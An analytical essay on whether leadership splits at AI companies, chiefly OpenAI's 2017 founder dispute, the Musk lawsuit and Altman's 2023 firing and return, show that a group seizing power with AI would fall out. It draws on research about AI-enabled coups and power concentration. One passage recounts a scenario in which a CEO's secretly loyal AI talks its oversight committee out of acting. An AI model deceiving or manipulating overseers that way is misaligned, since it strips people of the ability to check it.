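# Leadership splits inside AI companies as evidence on rivalry over AI control

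## The argument from company splits to ruling groups

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have had splits among their leaders. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever among its founders. Musk left the board in 2018 after a struggle over control of the organisation. Around the end of 2020, a group of senior staff left and later founded a competitor, Anthropic. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, by then the chief executive, and he returned within a week. Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, earlier that year, and he sued OpenAI in 2024.

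Some writers on AI and political power treat these quarrels as evidence about whether a handful of people who used AI to take over a state would stay united afterwards. A *ruling group* here means the few people whose agreement is needed to govern a state and who can remove one another. A *leadership split* is an open break among people who jointly control an organisation, ending in a removal, a departure or a lasting division.

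AI companies attract attention because their splits are documented. OpenAI alone has left a decade of emails and court exhibits, while nobody has yet observed a group ruling a country with AI that does the work of its army and civil service. But a company is very different from a state, and inferring from one to the other requires several premises, some weaker than others.

### The steps

The argument starts from the history of dictatorship. Authoritarian rulers have fallen less often to crowds in the street than to their own generals, ministers and party colleagues, who are closest to power and so best placed to take it.

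The argument then adds that AI could make rulers less dependent on other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that even dictators today need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and a workforce to produce. That dependence spreads power through a society even when the ruler doesn't want it to. *Extreme power concentration*, a map of the research field posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, explains that soldiers can refuse orders and officials can stall, so anyone planning a coup has a coordination problem: each officer wants to end up on the winning side and will join only if he expects the others to join. AI systems that simply obey would remove the need to persuade any of them.

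Automating the lower ranks does not by itself change the people at the top. If five people direct the systems that have replaced an army, each still has ambitions and reason to fear the other four. They may have more to fight over than before, since the winner would no longer have to share the proceeds with a large body of supporters. On this argument, a group that ruled through AI would probably fall out, because the people who run AI companies already do.

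The premise about technology is in tension with the premise about rivalry, because AI could replace the followers who gave rivals their power. Those who overthrew dictators in the past had their own supporters, such as a general's troops or a party secretary's party. Once AI does the work of those supporters, a member of the ruling group brings only his share of command over the AI. Suppose the AI systems act only on orders that three of the five members approve. Any three can then remove a fourth, and factions and betrayals continue much as before. But if the systems obey one particular member whenever orders conflict, he can remove the other four at will, and the five are no longer a ruling group in any useful sense. Forethought expects that a coup leader could even replace his closest allies with loyal AI. The argument therefore holds only if command over the AI stays divided, which rivalry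 within the group does not guarantee.

Small groups may also be the wrong thing to study. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by Alex Kastner from October 2025, says in a footnote that many of today's most prominent authoritarian regimes look more like one-person takeovers than small-group conspiracies. Kastner gives no count to support this. But if he is right, the typical case begins with a single dominant person, and a theory about quarrels among equals would cover fewer regimes than it seems to.

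### Who uses the episodes, and for what

The argument usually appears in a sentence or footnote of a text about something else, and writers have rarely developed it in detail. They also draw different conclusions from the same disputes.

People who worry about the automation of AI research see the boardroom and courtroom battles as an early struggle over the means of producing AI. They fear that a few executives would direct a company run mostly by AI, with fewer staff to object or alert the press. They also take the fights as a warning against trusting any particular leader, since the person in charge at the start may not be in charge for long. Concentrated control attracts challengers, and a few people are easier to bribe or threaten than a whole company, so they see this instability as part of the danger.

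Others cite the broken alliance between OpenAI and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement some of whose members backed the company in its early years. They use it to warn anyone tempted to help a friend seize power before an enemy does. Only one person or a very small group can end up in control, they argue, and allies turn on each other, so the helper will most likely be among the losers. They say it would be wiser to join everyone else in preventing the seizure.

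AI Futures Project uses the record in a third way. Kastner quotes emails that OpenAI's founders exchanged in 2017 to show that fear of an AI-enabled dictatorship was part of the reason for founding the company and making it a nonprofit. In his scenario, the government puts the leading AI company under a committee of egotistical overseers, a few of whom consider taking more power for themselves. The heads of competing companies distrust the chief executive and demand checks on his AI. He still wins, because his AI, which is secretly loyal to him, talks the committee members out of acting, and officials dismiss the competitors' suspicions as envy. Assuming the AI itself does not take over, the project's team puts the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, and higher if groups are counted as well as individuals. Kastner says these figures are guesses.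 The scenario is still a useful corrective, because the rivalry in it is real but does not stop the chief executive from taking power.

*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a contrasting scenario. The US government merges the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives, on which one company secures three of nine seats. By 2035 the executives of two companies jointly steer the council, and none of them turns against the others. Hadshar calls the scenario very stylised, and she assumes the executives would stay united without arguing for it. Readers who have the OpenAI story in mind will find that assumption hard to believe, though Kastner's committee may make it seem more plausible.

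Both Hadshar and Forethought do rely on rivalry at an earlier stage, before anyone has taken control. Hadshar is optimistic partly because most powerful people would lose if a competitor took everything. Forethought expects that leaders who cannot know who would win have good reason to support strong safeguards now, and could then keep each other in check. This reasoning applies to rivals who still have separate companies, offices and armies. It does not settle whether people would keep checking each other after jointly taking control, and the company fights may be better evidence about the earlier stage than the later one.

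The literature is thin because very few people work on the subject. *Extreme power concentration*, the LessWrong map, estimates that perhaps a dozen people work full-time on AI-driven concentration of power. Hadshar knows of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who work on reducing the risk, and of fewer who do so full-time.

### How people hold control of a company

Judging what a company split shows requires knowing what the parties were fighting over. *Control rights* are the legal powers to make a company's decisions: board seats, voting shares, the terms of its charter, and the power to hire and fire its chief executive.

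In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share. The directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him, and the chief executive runs the staff. To be sure of keeping his job, a chief executive therefore needs either control of most of the votes or the support of most of the directors. A large minority stake is not enough if the other shareholders combine against him.

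Founders can keep control of a company without owning most of its shares by issuing themselves stock with extra votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's class of shares carries ten votes each, which gives him a majority of the votes with a minority of the shares. Directors who tried to dismiss him would soon lose their seats. Colleagues may quarrel with a founder in that position as bitterly as anywhere else, but the quarrel can end only with somebody else leaving.

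A nonprofit parent, by contrast, has no shareholders. Its directors commonly choose their own successors, and its charter binds them to a stated mission instead of to investors' returns. When a nonprofit controls a commercial subsidiary, the subsidiary's investors may have no vote on who runs it. OpenAI had this structure in November 2023, which is why its board could dismiss a chief executive whom the investors wanted to keep.

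Money and computing power give another kind of leverage. According to OpenAI's published account of its dispute with Musk, the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. That July, Sutskever wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, though he believed the total could stay under $10 billion. Sums like these are hard to raise from donations. Whoever can provide them has leverage over the company even without a board seat, because a funder can stop paying and a supplier of computing can decline to renew a contract. These are not control rights, since neither party can make decisions for the company. But they determine which decisions the company can carry out, so a supplier may be able to block a plan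 even when the person behind it controls the board.

Staff have leverage too, mainly through *exit*, which means leaving the group with their freedom, skills and often their wealth instead of continuing to fight inside it. The founders disagreed about how much leverage this gave. Musk had told the others that their ability to leave was their greatest power. In the reply, which Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces, Sutskever disagreed, arguing that once the company was really on its way to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it. Musk's view implies that people who can leave will always restrain a leader, while Sutskever's implies that this restraint weakens as the technology improves and is weakest when a leader could do the most harm. The departures since then fit Musk's view reasonably well, because people who left found investors willing to fund them. But they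 don't test Sutskever's prediction, because the companies they left had not reached the point he was describing.

### Three claims and how to test them

People who cite the company fights tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that groups controlling AI split, and testing it means counting how often they do. One would list every group that has led a major AI company, choose a period, and apply the same definition of a split throughout, including to partings that made no news. The main hazard is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when some cases are more likely to be seen than others. A lawsuit between founders puts thousands of pages on the public record. Founders who get along leave no court record, so the available documents can make them seem rarer than they are.

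A stronger claim is that these groups split *because of* AI control. Founders of ordinary start-ups also part, over money, credit, workload or dislike, so the frequency of splits at AI companies supports the claim only if it exceeds the *base rate* (how often splits happen in a comparable population). The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds one gave the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards.

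A single split is weak evidence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose half of ordinary founding teams split within ten years, and that the figure for AI companies would be 60% if control of AI drives people apart. One split at an AI company then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, which should move someone who began at even odds on that hypothesis to about 55%. An AI company that stays together has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, and the two cases together leave that person at 49%. Even a dramatic split counts for no more than this if ordinary companies produce similar stories at nearly the same rate. The episodes at OpenAI should not each be counted as a separate factor of 1.2, because they involve the same people, the same charter and some of the same grudges.

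Documents from the time can be better evidence than a count of splits if they show what the parties were fighting about. In a September 2017 email, as Futurism reports, Sutskever warned Musk that the structure under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". A dispute at an ordinary software start-up would be unlikely to produce that sentence, so its likelihood ratio is well above that of a departure alone. However, people bargaining over who will be chief executive have a strong incentive to put their case in terms of principle, and a warning about dictatorship can strengthen their position. A harder test is whether anyone gave up money or position because of the stated worry.

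The argument depends most on the claim that a split limits the winner's power, since splits would do little to restrain a would-be dictator who always won them. To test this, one can compare control rights before and after a split, including who can fire the leader, how many directors owe him their seats, and whether any loser keeps a veto or a claim that a court will hear. If one person ends a split with more control than before, the outcome is *consolidation* and counts against the argument's claim. The comparison should be repeated some years later, because a settlement that looks balanced at signing can come to favor one side once press attention fades.

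Limits inside the organisation also have to be counted separately from limits outside it. A chief executive might drive out all his opponents, gain full command of the board, and then face a *rival lab*, an AI company his opponents have founded to compete with him. His power is still limited, but only because his opponents could leave, investors were willing to back them, and courts let them work where they pleased. A ruling group that controls a state's courts and borders may allow none of these. The Soviet leadership split repeatedly in the 1920s. Stalin defeated Trotsky, then Zinoviev and Kamenev, then Bukharin, and each victory left fewer people able to remove him.

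## The OpenAI founders' fight over control, 2017 to 2026

OpenAI's founders were arguing about who should control advanced AI years before anyone could build it. They started the organisation in 2015 partly to keep Google, which owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, from building it first. In February 2016 Musk complained to Brockman about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April, answering a journalist's question, he wrote that no single company or person should control AI and that this was why OpenAI existed. Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong compilation of emails from the later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

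The founders accepted control by a few people. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it whenever the right use wasn't obvious. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". That board never formed, and Musk and Altman became co-chairs instead. The fight began in 2017, when Musk asked for more control than the other founders had.

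### The terms on offer in 2017

By July 2017 Brockman and Sutskever believed that the cost of computing meant OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and Musk was open to the idea. On 13 July Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, Musk's employee and go-between with OpenAI, that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step.

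Later that month Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis what they wanted, and she sent Musk a summary. She wrote that their one non-negotiable demand seemed to be an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. She thought they would accept Musk having nearly full control for the first two or three years, if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company and a wider group could overrule him in extreme cases. After that he would have to give up his majority. Each of them also wanted a stake somewhat larger than a tenth of Musk's. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start a company.

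The talks went on anyway. In text messages on 4 September, Brockman and Zilis discussed Musk's wish for 50 to 60% of the shares, which one of them called fairly non-negotiable. OpenAI attributes that remark to Zilis and *OpenAI Email Archives* to Brockman, but either way it is a second-hand report of Musk's position. OpenAI also says Musk told them he would need to be chief executive, and that on one call he said he didn't care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

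Musk described his plan for the board in an email of 13 September. Investors in the first funding round, mostly Musk, would appoint four directors. Holders of ordinary shares would elect three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to twelve or sixteen members as new investors and independent directors joined. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else on such a board opposed the founders, the founders should probably lose.

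However, Musk could have stopped the board from growing. Under his proposal, adding or removing a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of them could block a newcomer. His four appointees could have kept the board at seven, and kept their majority, indefinitely. He may not have intended this, since he wrote that he was very tired and that the plan was only approximately right. By then, both sides had more or less accepted that Musk would control the company at first, but they still disagreed about whether anything would make him give up that control.

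Two days later Musk's wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose.

### The "AGI dictatorship" email

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been considering a final commitment the day before and had realised they were making a mistake. OpenAI's goal, they said, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. They told Musk it was therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when they could design another that avoided this.

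Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI. They doubted that he would keep to this, because he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. OpenAI's published version of the dictatorship passage matches *OpenAI Email Archives* word for word, and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the lines about absolute control in the same form.

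The email also questioned Altman's motives. Sutskever and Brockman credited him with standing up to Musk during the talks, but they could not understand why he wanted the chief executive's title so much. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing Musk on control, because they thought their equity was good enough.

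Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. They could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool giving them free money for a start-up. Altman answered the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Brockman and Sutskever soon told Zilis that they wanted to continue with it too. Altman also told her that he had lost a lot of trust in them, and he took ten days away to think about how much he wanted to work with them.

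OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, a reply to one of Musk's court filings, says that negotiations ended when the company refused to give him full control. The emails mostly support this, except that it was Musk who declared the discussions over. Sutskever and Brockman had raised their objection and asked all four to meet that same day.

### Brockman's notes and Musk's departure

The lawsuit later depended on the assurances Musk received that autumn. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted from Brockman's personal notes, which had come out during the case. In September he had written that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and had asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought that accepting Musk's terms would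 destroy both their ability to choose and "the economics".

On 6 November, after Brockman and Altman had told Musk that they were keeping the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a for-profit. He did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He wrote that in truth they wanted Musk out. He also wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would "steal the non-profit from him" and be "pretty morally bankrupt".

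Money was still short. Musk had stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million, and OpenAI says that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, bridged the gap. On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". The next day he forwarded an email from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, and added that Karpathy was exactly right. Karpathy's most promising option was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", so that sales of self-driving vehicles could pay for the research. (Gonzalez Rogers attributes the phrase to Musk, but the email shows that Karpathy wrote it.)

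OpenAI says the merger would have brought an immediate budget of a billion dollars, but that its staff did not want to work at Tesla. For Sutskever and Brockman, joining Tesla would also have made the control problem worse. In September they had objected even to buying a chip start-up through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximise shareholders' returns.

Musk resigned on 20 February 2018 and told OpenAI's staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. He kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020, which brought his donations to about $38 million. No one else gained the powers he had wanted, at least on paper. When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control of it and could dismiss Altman, who was now chief executive. Only three of the board's eight members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company, and only a minority of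 directors could hold a financial stake.

### From rival lab to courtroom

By OpenAI's account, Musk founded xAI in March 2023. He first sued OpenAI early the next year, and it responded by publishing some of his old emails. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), OpenAI said he was lashing out after failing to make it part of Tesla. He filed a new suit in federal court in August 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) noted that he added xAI as a plaintiff that November. A commercial competitor was now asking the court to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose.

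In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares. Fortune (2025) attributes the plan to OpenAI's need for more capital. Two months later Musk led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board's refusal ended the bid, because the nonprofit had no shareholders from whom Musk could buy stock to get around the directors. The bid is equally consistent with Musk objecting, as a donor, to insiders taking a charity's property for too little money and with him trying again, as a competitor, for the control he had failed to get in 2017.

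In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, and that she pointed to evidence that he had considered converting OpenAI himself. In January 2026 she sent the main claims to trial. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told Bloomberg Government that the ruling confirmed substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances" (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). But the judge wrote only that Brockman's notes could suggest an intent to deceive, and at that stage she had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk.

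Opening statements followed in Oakland on 28 April 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk was seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. On 18 May the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that they had deliberated for about two hours. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day.

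The verdict doesn't show whether the jury believed Musk about the broken promises, because the verdict form covered only timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). California law gives people three years to sue for fraud after they discover it or should have discovered it. Musk filed in August 2024, so his fraud claim failed if he knew or should have known of the fraud before August 2021. OpenAI argued that he had suspected a swindle in 2017, that Altman had sent him the terms of the new for-profit company in 2018, and that Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment in it in 2019. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he learned the full extent only in 2023.

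Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That summer, IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described the appeal as something he had vowed to do. In July, MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported a notice of appeal in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing data-centre secrets by hiring xAI staff. Even if Musk appeals and wins on timing, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI wronged him.

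### Two accounts of the same events

In Musk's account, OpenAI's leaders betrayed a charity. He says he donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its work openly. When he suspected in 2017 that the others wanted a company, he told them to leave or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and they assured him they would keep it one. They later moved nearly all of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, into a for-profit company in which Microsoft agreed to invest $13 billion between 2019 and early 2023. Brockman's notes are the best evidence for this account. Some support also comes from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who had no reason to help Musk. According to Gonzalez Rogers's order, Scott wondered in a 2018 internal message whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans.

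Musk's own emails and actions make it harder to believe that he always regarded a nonprofit structure and open research as fixed conditions. Before OpenAI launched, he suggested that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. In January 2016 Sutskever told him that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and Musk replied, "Yup". In 2017 Musk had a for-profit company registered and sought most of its shares.

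According to OpenAI, Musk tried to take control and failed. In its account, everyone agreed that a for-profit company was the next step, but Musk demanded to run it and the others refused. He then proposed merging OpenAI with Tesla, left when they rejected that too, and sued only once he had a competing company and OpenAI was succeeding without him. Musk's September 2017 email about the board supports much of this. But OpenAI's account does not adequately address what happened next. By the end of that month, Musk was asking for a commitment to the nonprofit, and Brockman privately doubted the assurances that he and Altman gave Musk.

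The two accounts are compatible, and the verdict rules out neither. Musk may have wanted control of OpenAI and also been misled by the people who refused to give it to him.

These sources are not equally reliable. By 2026 Musk owned a rival lab, and Altman and Brockman led the company whose structure and leadership were at stake, so all three had large financial reasons to remember 2017 in their own favor. The emails predate any lawsuit, but their writers were bargaining, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish in 2024. Brockman's notes are better evidence of motive because he wrote them for himself, and parts of them damage his own side. Musk's testimony that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017 is also fairly credible because it went against his own interest, helping OpenAI argue that he sued too late.

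### Whether the founders split over AI

Most of the founders' disputes were common ones for a start-up. Musk, the rich backer, wanted a majority of the shares and the top job, while the people doing the work wanted a bigger stake and a say in decisions. Brockman's notes mention money and freedom from Musk more than the fate of the world. If these were the only documents, the case would be weak evidence that groups split because of rivalry over AI control.

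Zilis's August summary is the better evidence for that claim. She worked for Musk, was writing to him privately and said she was not advocating for anything, yet she listed a ban on one person's absolute control of AGI as the point on which Brockman and Sutskever would not compromise. She sent the summary more than three weeks before the "Honest Thoughts" email, so they did not invent the worry at the last minute to get out of a deal.

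The timing of their demand also fits a real concern about AGI. In July Sutskever had told Musk that computers might be powerful enough for AGI in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take two to four years more. Musk's initial two or three years of control would have ended well before then. Founders who mainly wanted to run the company would have cared most about those first years, when it would choose its products and hire its staff. Brockman and Sutskever were willing to let Musk have control in those years, but insisted on limits for the later period, when they expected the technology to matter.

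They made some sacrifices over the worry, but not enough to prove it was decisive. They told Musk they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire, and they lost a very rich backer by objecting. But they kept their positions, and Brockman expected to do better financially without Musk. Musk's conduct is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI says that it later offered him equity in the for-profit several times and that he declined. That would be odd for someone interested only in money, but he had also lost any prospect of running the company.

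The participants in this split said more plainly than those in any other at an AI company that they were fighting over control of future AI. OpenAI then had 55 employees and about 600 graphics processors, and was best known for winning at a video game. None of the participants could have used AGI against the others. When Musk lost, he gave up a board seat at a charity but kept Tesla and SpaceX, and five years later he was able to start his own AI company.

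## The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had refused to let one person have absolute control of AGI. Six years later OpenAI still formally met their condition, because a majority of the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive. Altman liked to say in public that the board could fire him and that this was important. The board fired him on Friday 17 November 2023, but he was chief executive again by the following Wednesday.

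### A year of waiting

The most detailed first-hand account of the preparation comes from Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. Lawyers questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit, and a LessWrong user posted part of the transcript, which runs to more than 350 pages, as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. The post omits, for example, Sutskever's answer when Musk's lawyer asked why the board took Altman back.

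Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removing Altman had not seemed feasible. He said he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

Sutskever waited because he did not have the votes to remove Altman. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12* (2025), a commentary on Keach Hagey's investigation for the Wall Street Journal, counts nine directors before the trouble began. Five directors other than Sutskever were loyal to Altman, so Sutskever could have found at most four votes. Three of the loyal directors then left, and Altman did not replace them. On the remaining board of six, Altman and Brockman would oppose a dismissal, so it needed the votes of all four other directors. These were Sutskever and three independent directors who did not work for the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran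 the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Altman may have been trying to change those numbers himself. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's report, Altman falsely told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board over the article. If an ally of Altman's had replaced Toner, the board would have split three to three, leaving no majority to dismiss him. Sutskever testified that he found the article close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and that at one point he supported removing Toner. A few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman.

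By then Sutskever had told the independent directors what he thought of Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On the first page he accused Altman of lying consistently, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared leaks. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

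Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and so did many of the stories. For instance, Sutskever had written that the start-up incubator Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Murati also told him that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, which he did not check either. His memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

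More thorough checking would have been risky, since every extra interview was another chance for Altman to hear about the directors' plans. It was hard to prepare in secret and also build a case that others would accept. The directors chose secrecy, which got them through the vote but left them with little they could show anyone afterwards.

### Friday to Wednesday

Altman was in Las Vegas that Friday for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. He asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's article on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive. The four remaining directors then held all the control rights at OpenAI. Altman had none, and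 Microsoft, the largest investor, had never had a vote.

The executives soon told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever recalled that she put it even more directly. He testified that he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but that in November 2023 he definitely did not. The four directors had agreed to dismiss Altman, but they had not agreed on what they would sacrifice to keep him out.

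They then considered a proposal for Anthropic, a competitor, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Toner told the other directors about it on the Saturday or Sunday. Sutskever did not know which side had made the first approach. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. The Amodeis were excited by the idea but raised practical difficulties, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal, but he remembered the other directors as far more supportive, Toner most of all. 93.5 The Lloyd reported that he confirmed the talks at the 2026 trial.

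A merger could have made Dario Amodei the head of OpenAI, as The Information pointed out when the deposition became public. The directors were acting against a chief executive they thought they could not supervise, but the merger, one of the remedies they discussed, would have concentrated control of AI further by putting two of the leading companies under one management. A leadership split can therefore increase or reduce the number of independent competitors.

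Murati was working against the board that had appointed her. She kept in close touch with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and exchanged messages with Altman. When Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she texted back, "Sam this is very bad", according to trial exhibits that CBS News quoted. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* describes other messages in which she warned him that the board was replacing him with a "rando Twitch guy". The board replaced Murati that Sunday with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. It had now named two chief executives in three days. It still had the right to appoint them, but the company's senior staff were not following the people it chose.

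Nadella then publicly offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to come with him. That Monday, staff circulated a letter threatening to resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless the board gave way. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg. Murati signed first, according to Hao's book. Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman he was fired.

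Sutskever's reversal made no legal difference, because D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still held three of the four board seats left after Altman and Brockman had gone. They could have kept Altman out for as long as they liked, but on the Tuesday night they agreed to take him back.

Under the agreement, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but did not at first rejoin the board.

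### Why the right to fire was not enough

The directors could decide who ran OpenAI but could not make anyone work there. They also depended on Microsoft for money and the computing power to build OpenAI's models. In return, Microsoft had the right to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, as Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* explains in a Romanian summary of Forbes's reporting.

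Nadella's offer made the staff's threat to resign much more credible. Seven hundred people who resign normally have to find new jobs separately, and a research team loses much of its value when it scatters. OpenAI's employees could have moved together, still under Altman, to Microsoft, which already had the computers and a licence to the technology. The directors would have kept OpenAI's charter, its name and the legal right to appoint its chief executive, but the company would have had almost no staff.

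The letter also solved a coordination problem like the one officers face in a coup. An employee who resigned alone would have lost a job and achieved nothing, but signing a conditional threat alongside hundreds of others was much less risky, and each new signature made the next one safer. Signatures from Murati, whom the board had just replaced as interim chief executive, and from a director who had voted for the firing must have helped by showing everyone else which side was winning.

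Sutskever had not foreseen any of this. Hagey wrote that he expected the employees to cheer, but Sutskever corrected this in his deposition, saying he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He had spent a year considering whether the votes on the board were favourable, but he seems to have given little thought to whether the company would accept the result.

The letter is weaker evidence of loyalty to Altman than the number of signatures suggests. Many employees owned equity that would have lost value if OpenAI had collapsed, and once most colleagues had signed, refusing to sign carried its own risks. Sutskever, however, testified that he was not concerned about losing his own equity. Murati, who did so much to bring Altman back, testified that he had undermined her and had not always been candid, but she wanted him back because OpenAI was, in her words, "at catastrophic risk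 of falling apart" (Eastern Eye, *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*). She particularly feared that researchers would go to Google's DeepMind or Musk's xAI. Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reports her testimony that both were recruiting aggressively that weekend. Her plan for holding the company together included rallying staff around its biggest partners, Microsoft and Salesforce.

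Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have collapsed, because the board gave in before the employees carried out their threat. Murati said in June 2026 that the company would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted. She led the effort to restore Altman, so she has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if Altman had not threatened to destroy it.

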